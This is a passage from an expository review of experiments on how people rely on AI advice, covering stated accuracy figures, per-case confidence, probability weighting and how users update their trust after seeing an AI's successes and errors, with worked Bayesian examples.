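The size of the discount matters most when it could change what the user does. The family doctor is right 80% of the time, and the program scored 90% on 1,000 old photographs. Suppose she expects it to do five points worse on her own patients, give or take another five. More old photographs wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, and because of it the 1,000 photographs count for only about as much as 50 of her own patients (0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 51). Combined with her earlier expectation of 60%, held as firmly as before, this puts the program at about 81%, just above her own 80%, so she should follow it. If she expects a drop of ten points, the estimate is 77%, and she should keep to her own judgement.

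## How a stated accuracy figure changes reliance

The doctor in that calculation changes what she does as soon as the program's estimated accuracy passes her own. Real people rarely do this. In experiments, they follow an AI more when its stated accuracy is 90% or higher, but stated figures between 60% and 76% have made little or no difference, even when the AI was clearly better than the people using it.

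### The speed-dating experiments

Yin and colleagues recruited 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had each of them make 40 predictions about real speed dates. For each prediction, participants read about a speed dater and the person they had met, including the speed dater's ratings of that person's attractiveness, sincerity and other qualities. Participants predicted whether the speed dater wanted a second date, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

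A fifth of the participants read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had predicted correctly for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the speed daters in a large dataset, and saw the figure again beside every prediction. Each statement was true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those scores on 500 held-out speed daters. All four models gave identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so any difference in reliance came from the stated figure alone.

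He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) summarise the results of an experiment that preceded the one they ran for *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. Without a stated accuracy figure, people's final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time, and people switched to its answer in about 30% of disagreements. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% changed neither rate, but stating 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction, on top of a flat $1.50 payment, had no detectable effect.

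So reliance rose in a step, somewhere between a stated accuracy of 70% and 90%. Sensible users would also start following the model at some threshold, but for most of these participants the threshold was too high. Based on the numbers Yin and colleagues report, only about 11% of participants scored above 70% on their own in the first 20 tasks. Nearly nine in ten should therefore have switched whenever a 70% model disagreed with them, but people who read that figure followed the model no more than people who were shown no figure. Participants didn't know their own scores and may have thought they could beat a 70% model.

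### After seeing the model at work

After 20 predictions, a screen showed each participant their own score and the model's, which was always 80% in this first experiment. The stated figure still affected reliance afterwards, but it now explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching. He and colleagues write that the observed accuracy cancelled the stated figure's effect. That overstates the result, because people who had read a figure of 60% still switched less often than people who had read 90% or 95%.

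Agreement with the model rose in every group, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and had just learned that it scored 80%. Had they judged the model against its advertised accuracy, they should have followed it less. Yin and colleagues think that people compared the model with themselves instead. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model. The screen showed participants their own score as well as the model's, and for most people their own was probably the bigger surprise. As an easy remedy, the researchers suggest letting people try a task alone and see their score before they start using a model.

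A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90% when the model then got either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 predictions right. To help judge how much weight 20 cases deserve, the table shows how likely a score at least that far from the stated accuracy would be if that accuracy were true for these speed dates.

| Model's score on the first 20 | Chance if 60% is true | Chance if 90% is true | Did people who read 90% still follow it more than people who read 60%? |
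|---|---|---|---|
| 11 right | 40% | 0.006% | No difference detected |
| 16 right | 5% | 13% | Yes |
| 20 right | 0.004% | 12% | Yes |

A model that is right 90% of the time gets 11 or fewer out of 20 about once in 17,000 attempts, so the people who gave up on the 90% claim after seeing that score were being sensible. A perfect score is even stronger evidence against the 60% claim, but people who had read that claim still followed the model less than the others did, immediately after watching it get everything right. People seem to have discounted a high stated accuracy after poor performance more than they discounted a low one after perfect performance.

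I would not lean on that contrast too heavily, and Yin and colleagues don't make it. 

The 11-out-of-20 and 20-out-of-20 groups saw different speed dates, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there was none. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated figures that were further apart, 50% and 90%. This time the figure affected how much people followed the model even after it had scored only 55%. The experiment also varied the model's early score while keeping its later predictions the same, and people followed it more after a better start, whatever figure they had read.

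People's disappointment with a model can also outweigh seeing it do better than they did. In the second experiment, some people read that the model was 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%. They followed it no more than before, even though their own scores were lower still.

### Making the figure easier to understand

Perhaps people underuse an accuracy figure because they don't understand what it means. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who approved or rejected ten loan applications. They made a decision on each application, saw an AI's recommendation, and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation, another also read that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third read that figure with a comparison to something about as reliable: the five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains, or the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against covid.

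The AI was right about seven of the ten applications. Participants' final answers were right 54% of the time with the AI's recommendation alone, 55% with its accuracy figure added, and 48% with both the figure and a comparison. Neither the figure nor the comparisons had a significant effect on any measure of reliance. People who knew the subject of their comparison well said they understood the system better and found the comparison more useful, but they didn't rely on the AI any differently. Skill with numbers made no detectable difference either. About a quarter of the people who disliked the comparisons said the percentage had been clear enough by itself.

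The finding is closer to the speed-dating results than it first appears, since a stated 70% had no effect there either. The reason the comparisons lowered accuracy is less clear. He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons reminded people that the AI could be wrong. One participant wrote that even weather experts "cannot be 100% sure at all times". But the loss was less than one application in ten, and a follow-up with 248 people couldn't be used to check it because all of them saw comparisons. In the follow-up, people relied on the AI equally whether the comparison was with trains, weather or vaccines.

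He and colleagues suggest that the main result occurs because people overrate their own ability to judge loans. People who think they are right 80% of the time have a reason to ignore an AI with a stated accuracy of 75%, even if they understand that figure clearly. This explanation fits the speed-dating results, but the researchers didn't ask participants how well they thought they were doing, so it remains a guess.

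The choice of applications also complicates the interpretation. In a pilot, 20 people working without the AI got 43% right, which is worse than tossing a coin. They got 68% right on the applications the researchers had classed as easy and 20% on the hard ones. Most people will misjudge an applicant who looks safe on paper but isn't. Someone who judges ordinary applications fairly well could do badly on these ten without overrating her own ability, and she would have seen nothing on the screen to indicate that they were unusual.

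### When a figure is persuasive

The accuracy figure did much better in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues give the order in which the different displays finished, from worst to best:

1. no verdict from the AI
2. the AI's verdict alone
3. the verdict with a random heatmap
4. the verdict with similar reviews as examples
5. the verdict with a real heatmap, highlighting words in the review
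6. the verdict with a statement of the AI's accuracy

The displays ranked in the same order for how well people did and for how often they accepted the verdict. We should expect this when an AI is far better than its users, because anything that gets people to accept more of its answers will raise their score. People did better even with a random heatmap, which contains no information about the review, than with the verdict alone. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how persuasive each display was. Under every display, participants would have scored higher by always accepting the verdict.

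In the re-analysis, people who saw the accuracy figure were better at choosing which verdicts to overrule than people who saw the heatmap. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because an accuracy figure, unlike a heatmap, gives information about how the AI's verdicts relate to the truth.

### One figure for everything, or one for each case

Many systems can also report a confidence level for each answer, which is in principle more useful than an overall figure. Suppose a person who is 75% sure of her own answer on every question uses the same 80% AI. If she knows only the overall figure, she should always follow the AI, and she will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose the AI reports 95% confidence on half the questions and 65% on the rest, and that these numbers are accurate. She should follow it on the 95% questions and trust herself on the others, which makes her right (95 + 75) /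 2 = 85% of the time.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of information in *Beyond Predictions*. They recruited 272 people to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions after ten practice cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group with the AI saw only its predictions, a second also read an explanation of the 80% figure, and a third also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. The fourth also saw the overall figure and the AI's accuracy for people similar to the one being judged. To calculate the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler program to recognise where the AI tended to go wrong, and used it to sort the Californians into groups.

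People did better with any information about the AI's performance than with none. The two kinds of case-by-case information, accuracy for similar people and confidence, also helped people tell when to trust a prediction. Accuracy for similar people helped slightly more, but with only about 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Everyone also learned after each decision whether they had been right, so by the end all the groups had plenty of other evidence about the AI.

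The test was demanding because the researchers chose cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a reassuringly high number. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) also reports a benefit from showing people how uncertain the AI was about each case. Seeing the AI's predictions greatly improved people's accuracy, and also seeing its uncertainty improved it slightly more, though this further gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy best when they saw the AI's uncertainty.

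Two other experiments, both cited by He and colleagues, had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that people switched more often to predictions that came with high confidence, while Green and colleagues found that confidence scores did not make people more accurate.

Showing confidence alone could also lead people to rely too much on an overconfident model. According to Behzad and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's confidence affects both how accurate people think it is and how willing they are to follow it. An overall accuracy figure offers some protection. If a model's confidence averages 95% but it was right in 80% of tests, anybody who sees both numbers can tell that it is overconfident.

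### Whether 90% counts as 90%

We have assumed so far that people who read "90%" treat it as 90%. Research on gambling choices suggests that they may not, because people tend to act as if high probabilities were lower than they are, and low probabilities higher.

Researchers can measure this with certainty equivalents, which work as follows. Suppose a gamble pays £100 if an AI with a stated accuracy of 90% is right, and nothing if it is wrong. What sure payment would be exactly as attractive? Someone who answers £81 is acting as if the chance were 81%, at least if money is worth the same to her pound for pound. That number is called a decision weight. A standard formula turns a stated probability *p* into a decision weight:

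w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, people take probabilities at face value. The smaller γ is, the more they squeeze probabilities towards the middle. Suppose γ is 0.75. For a stated 90%, 0.9^0.75 is about 0.924 and 0.1^0.75 is about 0.178. These add up to 1.102, which becomes 1.138 when raised to the power 1/0.75. The weight is then 0.924 / 1.138, or about 0.81. The same steps give the other values.

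| Stated figure | 10% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as | 16% | 47% | 54% | 62% | 71% | 81% | 88% |

Wording could matter too. Under this formula, "correct 80%" counts as a 71% chance of being right, while "incorrect 20%" counts as a 25% chance of being wrong, and so a 75% chance of being right. Although the two phrases mean the same thing, the AI's implied accuracy is four points higher when the supplier states its error rate. This is only a calculation, and it doesn't account for any tendency to dwell on mistakes once they are mentioned.

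Printing a higher number to correct for the distortion would mislead every user who takes percentages at face value. For users to treat a true 90% as 90%, the supplier would have to print about 96%, which would be a false statement about the test.

The formula is a weak basis for any such correction. Published estimates of γ vary, and each would call for a different correction. More importantly, a decision weight may not reflect what someone believes. A person can fully believe that an AI is right 90% of the time and still prefer a sure £81 because she dislikes risk. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty* that people who are unsure which choice is best for them respond less to probabilities, so their decisions drift towards the middle. If this helps explain the curve, then the curve partly measures how hard people find the gamble, and a simpler decision about the same AI might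 produce a flatter or steeper one.

Even if the distortion is real, it might not change whom people follow. If a doctor discounts her own 80% accuracy and the program's 90% in the same way, treating them as 71% and 81%, the program still looks more accurate. The distortion matters when she discounts the program's stated accuracy but not her confidence in her own judgment.

### Being told about an unfamiliar AI

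Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured beliefs directly in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice). They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

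Half the participants received no information about the AI. The other half read that it was right about 76% of the time, better than most humans but worse than the very best, and that a research team in Zurich had developed its underlying algorithms. With every verdict, they also read that the AI correctly classified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. Most suppliers give their customers much less information than this.

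Stating the AI's accuracy made almost no difference to how people used its advice. Counting any probability above 50% as a prediction of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it, with no significant difference between the groups. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, so people gained 4.4 of the 14.5 points they would have gained by always following it. At the end, the informed group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and the uninformed group at 67%. The information made individual estimates more accurate, though. The informed group missed the true figure by an average of 14 points, compared with 18 for the uninformed group.

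With γ at 0.75, the weighting formula turns a stated 76% into 67%, close to the informed group's 68%. But the uninformed group gave almost the same answer without seeing any figure, so this match is weak evidence of the distortion.

Participants also revised their estimates more when they had strongly disagreed with the AI than when they had been nearly undecided. When they had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI's verdict was "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they had started just below 50%, they moved by only about eight points. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives nearly the opposite pattern. The AI gives the verdict "over 21" for 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21, so the verdict should multiply the odds by 0.83 / 0.30, or about 2.8. That raises an estimate of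 2.5% to only 7%, and one of 45% to 69%.

The large revisions are easier to defend than the small ones. The calculation assumes that people's first answers are well calibrated, but people who are right 61.8% of the time overall probably shouldn't be 97.5% sure very often. It also assumes that the AI's errors don't tend to fall on the same faces as people's. People whose first answers were close to 50% made the least use of the AI, even though they were unsure and had almost nothing to lose by following an AI that is right three times in four. The large revisions did little for accuracy, because someone who moves from 2.5% to 32% is still predicting "under 21".

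In 79% of cases people didn't change their number, often because the AI agreed with them. But 32 participants never changed an answer in 160 rounds, even though their answers before the advice were no more accurate than anyone else's.

### Which errors recur

In the speed-dating, loan, hotel-review and photograph experiments, people would have done better by following the AI more often. In all four, the AI was better than nearly all the participants, so following it too seldom was the main mistake they could make. When Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as good as its users, people followed it slightly too often. The four experiments therefore don't show that people generally follow AI too little. Whether a typical user follows it too often or too seldom depends largely on how good the AI is at the task compared with the user.

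The finding that middling accuracy figures have little effect is more dependable. People who read that the AI was 70% accurate in the speed-dating experiment, 75% in the loan experiment or 76% in the photograph experiment behaved much like people given no figure. The most likely reason is that such figures are close to what people already expect of an AI, or of themselves. The photograph experiment supports the first explanation, since people given no figure guessed on average that the AI was 67% accurate. In the speed-dating experiment, people followed the model more after seeing both their own score and the model's, which supports the second. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations by telling some people only their own score and others only the AI's.

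The effects of presentation vary much more. An accuracy figure was the most effective display for hotel reviews but had no detectable effect on loans. Comparisons with trains and vaccines lowered accuracy in one experiment on one set of ten applications. Showing the AI's confidence in each case has helped in some experiments but not in others, and its value depends on whether that confidence is justified. None of these experiments tested doctors judging moles or experienced loan officers, who should know their own accuracy better than novices do. For that reason, they might make better use of a 75% figure or dismiss it more readily.

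## What people assume without a stated record, and what experience then changes

When people aren't told how accurate an AI is, they guess. The average guess was 67% in the photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues, and nearly as high in two other experiments. Such a guess can be reasonable and still do harm if the AI performs poorly.

### Advisers of unknown quality

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Americans written transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television game show. On the show, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and judges questioned them to find the real one. That person had to answer truthfully, but the other two could lie. Each participant read five transcripts and picked a contestant in each, then saw an AI's picks and could switch to them. A $3 bonus depended on their final answer to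 one randomly chosen transcript.

The AI was a version of GPT-4 that had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts, where random guessing would get 33%. The researchers varied its accuracy across three levels by choosing transcripts so that it was right about one, two or three of each participant's five. Half the participants read how many of the five the AI had got right, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

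| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | First answers right | Final answers right | Switched to the AI, out of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 25.5% | 22% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 25.1% | 14% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 37.5% | 24% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 44.0% | 17% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 47.9% | 25% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 46.2% | 23% |

Because the last column counts switches out of all transcripts, it runs lower than the switch fraction would.

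Without a stated figure, people switched about equally often whether the AI was good or bad. Among them, those with the 20% adviser scored 4.6 points below their own first answers. Those who knew it was a 20% adviser switched less and lost almost nothing.

Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as a recovery, but both groups finished at about 25%. The informed group had started lower, before it knew anything about the AI, and so had fewer right answers to lose. The uninformed group lost a little under half of its lead over the AI. If the informed group had lost the same share, it would have lost 2.5 points instead of 0.4. By this rough estimate, disclosure prevented a loss of about two points, and the rest of the difference between the groups' losses comes from their starting scores.

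Informed participants still switched to the 20% adviser's answer on 14% of transcripts, or about 0.7 times per person. They knew that the AI was right about exactly one of their five transcripts, so they may have been trying to identify that one. If so, they didn't succeed often enough to gain anything.

Disclosure made hardly any difference with the 60% adviser, probably because people had already guessed the figure. Whichever adviser they had, uninformed participants estimated on average that it was right on three in five transcripts. A separate group, who gave their estimate before seeing any of the AI's picks and earned $1.50 if it was correct, said the same. This estimate was close to the system's overall accuracy of 56%, and was far off only for the transcripts the researchers had picked to make the AI look poor.

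People still underused the good adviser. They would have scored 60% by always switching to its answer, but they ended at 46% to 48% with or without the figure. They were about 60% confident in their own first answers, though only 37% of those were right. Someone that confident would see no reason to switch to an AI that is right 60% of the time. This is the kind of overconfidence that He and colleagues suspected in their loan experiment.

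### An AI that predicts the user

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, deliberately left out the AI's record to see how much authority people would give the AI without it. They used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969.

A participant sees two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A always holds $1. She reads that an AI has already predicted her choice, so nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and it is empty if the AI predicted that she would take both.

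A simple argument for taking both boxes is that she gets a dollar more by adding Box A, whatever is in Box B. Philosophers call this causal reasoning, because it counts only what her choice can bring about. Evidential reasoning treats her choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, and people who take both usually leave with $1.

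In the first study, 41% of people took only Box B when they believed that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a second study with 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% for the AI and 15.3% for a random device. Exchanging a few messages with the AI first made no detectable difference. No AI had predicted anything in any of the studies, and participants had no information about the AI's reliability, but they estimated its accuracy at about 62%, compared with 50% for the random device.

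Naito and Shirado avoid calling the choice irrational, since evidential reasoning can justify giving up the sure dollar. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's prediction is right. On the evidential view, taking only Box B is worth 3*p* dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking only Box B is therefore worth more only if *p* is above two thirds. At 62%, it is worth $1.86, and taking both is worth $2.14.

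So the accuracy that people assumed was, on average, too low to justify taking only Box B, even on the reasoning that favours that choice. Individual guesses varied, and the reasoning did support the choice for anyone who put the AI's accuracy above 67%. But people who took only Box B did not rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than people who took both boxes did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they saw their own choice as connected to the prediction. The effect also occurs with human predictors. In written scenarios, such as a decision about a job interview, people gave up the sure benefit in 27% of cases when an AI had predicted their choice and in 37% when a human expert had.

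In a fourth study, people made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share taking only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last, twice the 15.3% seen with the random device.

Naito and Shirado slightly overstate this when they present it as continued faith after five failed predictions in a row, because the fifth choice came after only four rounds of feedback. The predictions had also failed only for people who took Box B alone, and anyone who took both boxes every time saw a perfect record. The 15.3% comes from a different study in which people chose once. Many people did keep making a choice that had earned them nothing, but we can't tell from the 30.6% how many of them had watched the AI fail four times.

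Over the five rounds, the AI's accuracy across all participants rose from 51% to 59%, although its predictions never changed. Accuracy rose because people learned to take both boxes, as the AI had predicted. A user's own behaviour can therefore improve the record she observes, which is a problem if she then uses that record to judge the AI.

### Doctors with wrong labels

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes the same trap in a medical experiment. In it, 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug still under development to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. The doctors saw each patient's label before deciding, and afterwards learned whether the patient had recovered.

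The labels did not predict how well the drug worked, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with it and 20% without it. Doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20). Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

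A doctor who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. She had to compare the two groups among only the patients who got the drug to see that the labels were worthless.

Even then, the average doctor had little evidence to learn from, having treated about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the other. With numbers that small, the recovery rates of two identical groups will often differ by 14 points or more by chance, so a doctor who initially believed in a gap of about 20 points would have seen little to rule it out. The doctors may have struggled to learn from the evidence, as Vinas and colleagues conclude, but the researchers asked for ratings only at the end, so nobody knows how large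 a gap the doctors expected at the start or how much their expectations changed.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0. The 118 doctors rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. These ratings are harder to excuse than those in the first experiment. An average doctor had treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and chance would rarely make the recovery rates of groups that size differ by more than 23 points.

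Some of this may be because the doctors misread the question and reported how often patients recovered on the drug, rather than how much the drug increased that rate. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Misreading would explain the high ratings, but not why the rating was about 20 points lower for patients with the unfavourable label, who recovered just as often.

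It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI, because no group of doctors worked without labels or with labels from another source. In an earlier study, the same team showed similar labels to members of the public without attributing the labels to an AI, and the participants made the same mistakes. Doctors who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels any more closely.

Vinas and colleagues note that the doctors also didn't know whether the AI had been tested. They think that the doctors probably assumed somebody had validated it, as they would with a new tool at work, and that a label such as "experimental" would have made them take the recoveries more seriously. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. If the first is right, the doctors trusted the AI more because they were told nothing about its validation.

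### How fast beliefs move

The doctors gave their opinion once, at the end. Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants work with an AI on three tasks of ten questions each. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on planning a trip and 90% on questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right, which makes it possible to see how much each success or failure changed their estimate.

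Under the updating rule from the family doctor's example, someone who expects 70% accuracy, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, should raise her estimate to about 73% after a right answer and lower it to about 64% after a wrong one. Participants adjusted their estimates in the correct direction, but only by about half as much as they should have under the rule.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data behind that average and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all from one question to the next. When people did change their estimate, they moved it about 95% as far as the rule required. The typical participant therefore left her estimate unchanged most of the time and occasionally moved it by roughly the right amount, rather than making every update half as large as it should have been.

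The 95% figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because it leaves out the cases where they should have changed their estimate but didn't. An unchanged estimate is also ambiguous, because the correct increase from 70% after a right answer is less than three points, and someone might notice the success without bothering to make such a small change on a slider. The researchers say their data can't distinguish beliefs that stayed the same from small changes that people didn't report.

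Rounding is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Some participants never changed their estimate within any of the three tasks. They began and ended about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, while everyone else cut their error from 30 points to 21. Both groups saw equally surprising results, so the first group also had reason to change their estimates.

If people notice each result but give it too little weight, they need to know how informative it is. If they don't react to most results, a running tally on the screen might help more, since "6 of the last 10 correct" is harder to overlook than the latest error. The researchers suggest such summaries but have not tested them.

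Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated it at the end of one task, their starting rating on the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants were dealing with a single AI, and a system that does one thing well is often better than average at others. In this experiment, however, the carry-over misled them. The AI was right nine times in ten on pictures but only three times in ten on grammar, which some participants did next.

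Ten points more belief in the AI raised the odds that someone would let it answer a question by about 21%, and ten points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The two effects are nearly equal in size, as they should be for a sensible user, but both are small. Someone who was equally likely to answer herself or let the AI answer would hand over about 55% of questions after her opinion of the AI rose by ten points. If she always chose whichever seemed better, she would switch from never handing over questions to always doing so once the AI seemed better than she was.

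### Streaks of success

A record has an order as well as a total, and an AI that got its last four answers right may look as if it is improving. For *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 810, after dropping the fastest and slowest. Everyone saw the same 24 records of eight successes and failures, and decided after each record whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One group believed the records came from AI models predicting share prices, another from people doing the same, and a third from rolls of a die that had to beat a hidden number.

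People relied heavily on the total number of successes. They were 56 points more likely to count on the AI when its record showed five or six successes than when it showed two or three. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and only 30 for dice. A simple comparison showed no reliable difference between how strongly people reacted to AI and human records, though a more detailed analysis showed a slightly stronger reaction to human ones.

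These are large effects for eight observations, and they seem to conflict with the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found. Much of the difference comes from measuring reliance as a yes/no choice, which can reverse after a modest change in belief. Suppose someone expects a forecaster to be right half the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten predictions. Six correct predictions out of eight should raise her estimate to 61%, and two out of eight should lower it to 39%. She should then rely on the next prediction in the first case and not in the second, even though her estimate moved only 11 percentage points in either case.

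People reacted least to the dice records, which is odd because those records were probably the strongest evidence. Participants knew that the hidden number stayed the same throughout a record, so six successes in eight suggested that the number was easy to beat. The same record is weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill, because few people can predict tomorrow's share price much better than chance.

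People were about as likely to count on an AI's next prediction when its successes came late as when they came early, though the more detailed analysis found a slight tendency to expect a run to end. For dice that tendency was much stronger, at about 14 points. Ignoring the order is correct if the AI is a fixed program, but the latest results deserve more weight if its supplier may have updated it halfway through.

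After the 24 records, participants learned how many of their own decisions had been right, and chose an AI or a human for one last round. The researchers had made some people do well and others badly by selecting real records that began identically and ended differently. Of the people who had been judging AI, 65% stayed with it after doing well and 47% after doing badly. Of those who had been judging humans, 25% stayed after doing well and 12% after doing badly. The drop after doing badly was not reliably larger for AI than for humans.

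About 80% of the people who had seen only dice chose the AI, so it was more popular with people who had no experience of it than with people who had just looked through 24 of its records, in which half the predictions were wrong. Boredom could also explain the difference, since most people who had been judging humans wanted a change too.

### When a few cases should outweigh a stated figure

Most users will have a stated figure from the supplier and a handful of cases of their own. Which they should rely on more depends on how many of their own cases it would take to be as informative as the stated figure.

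Suppose the family doctor is right about 80% of moles and believes that the program is right about 90%. She holds that belief with strength *S*, counted in her own patients. She then follows up *n* patients, and the program turns out to be right about *c* of them. By the updating rule, her new estimate is (0.9*S* + *c*) / (*S* + *n*). She should stop following the program when this falls below 0.8, which happens when

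0.8*n* − *c* > 0.1*S*.

The left side is how many fewer right answers the program has given than she would expect to give herself. The right side is the largest shortfall she should allow, which increases with the strength of the evidence for the stated figure.

If the figure is worth 50 of her own patients, the allowance is five. Among 20 patients, she would expect to be right about 16. If the program is right about 12, it is four behind, and her estimate of the program's accuracy is 57/70, or 81%. She should keep following it, although it has done clearly worse than she would have. If it is right about only ten, it is six behind, her estimate is 55/70, or 79%, and she should go back to her own judgement.

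| What the stated 90% is worth | Allowance | When to stop following, after 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of her own patients | 1 | 14 or fewer right |
| 50 of her own patients | 5 | 10 or fewer right |
| 200 of her own patients | 20 | Never |

The last row shows a case where the rule fails. If a program with a 90% record got all 20 of her patients wrong, a sensible doctor would stop using it and suspect a faulty camera or a bad update. The rule assumes that the stated figure and her own patients reflect the same fixed accuracy. Twenty errors out of 20 would be nearly impossible if that were true, which is a reason to drop the assumption. A stated figure will also rarely be worth 200 of a user's own cases, since even the 1,000 old photographs in the earlier example were worth only about 50.

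Her own cases can also mislead her, because she will usually learn the true diagnosis only when somebody removes the mole and sends it to a laboratory. If she sends only the moles that the program calls suspicious, she will learn about its false alarms but hardly ever about the cancers it missed, so twenty such follow-ups are not a fair sample of its work.

If she updated at half speed, like the average participant in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, ten right out of 20 would lower her estimate from 90% to about 84% instead of 79%, and she would keep following a program she should have dropped.

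### Too much reaction to errors, or too little

Other research seems to show the opposite. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms are more accurate than human forecasters. Biswas and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that a few visible errors lower trust more than Bayes' rule would justify, but participants in their own study reacted too little to both successes and failures. The disappointment Yin and colleagues found in their speed-dating experiments when a model fell short of its stated accuracy may be a sign of overreaction to errors.

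Some of the conflict comes from comparing choices with beliefs. The family doctor should abandon the program when her estimate slips from 81% to 79%. An observer who saw only that she had stopped using it after a few errors might call this an overreaction, although she had barely changed her mind. The same person can therefore show both the aversion Dietvorst and colleagues describe, which is measured by the forecaster people choose, and sluggish updating, which is measured by the numbers they report.

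Errors should also count for more than successes when people expect an AI to be good. Under the updating rule, a user who expects 90% accuracy should change that estimate nine times as much after a wrong answer as after a right one, because the wrong answer is more surprising. For a user who expects 60%, a wrong answer should count only one and a half times as much as a right one. A sharp reaction to an early error may therefore be correct. To show that people overreact, a researcher needs to know what accuracy they expected beforehand and how firmly they expected it.

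In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, people were slightly more likely to change their estimate after an AI error than after an equally surprising success, which is some sign of a small but real bias against errors. The researchers note that the difference could also come from people who had already rated the AI so highly that they had little room to go up. Two thirds of the estimates didn't move, so an average that changes slowly could easily hide a few strong reactions to errors.

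The evidence better supports the view that people change their beliefs about an AI too little, rather than too much, after seeing it work. This finding rests on thousands of reports compared with an explicit standard, although all of them come from one experiment with ten questions per task. Whether people also give up on a good AI too readily is a separate question. An experiment could answer it by showing everyone the same number of errors, early for some and late for others, and recording both what they believe about the AI and whether they keep using it.

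## The effect of naming the maker, the approver and the training data

Before the family doctor has followed up any patients, most of what she knows about the mole program may be who built it, who approved it and whose photographs it was trained on. Suppose the brochure mentions a famous technology company, a regulator's approval and 200,000 photographs from Australian clinics. These details could all reasonably affect how accurate she expects the program to be, even though none of them is an accuracy figure.

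The company's name is evidence of an AI's competence if the company's earlier programs did well at similar work. If the company is known for other products, such as telephones, the name mostly reflects its reputation. For example, hospitals knew Epic for its records software when they adopted its first sepsis model, which then did poorly in most outside tests.

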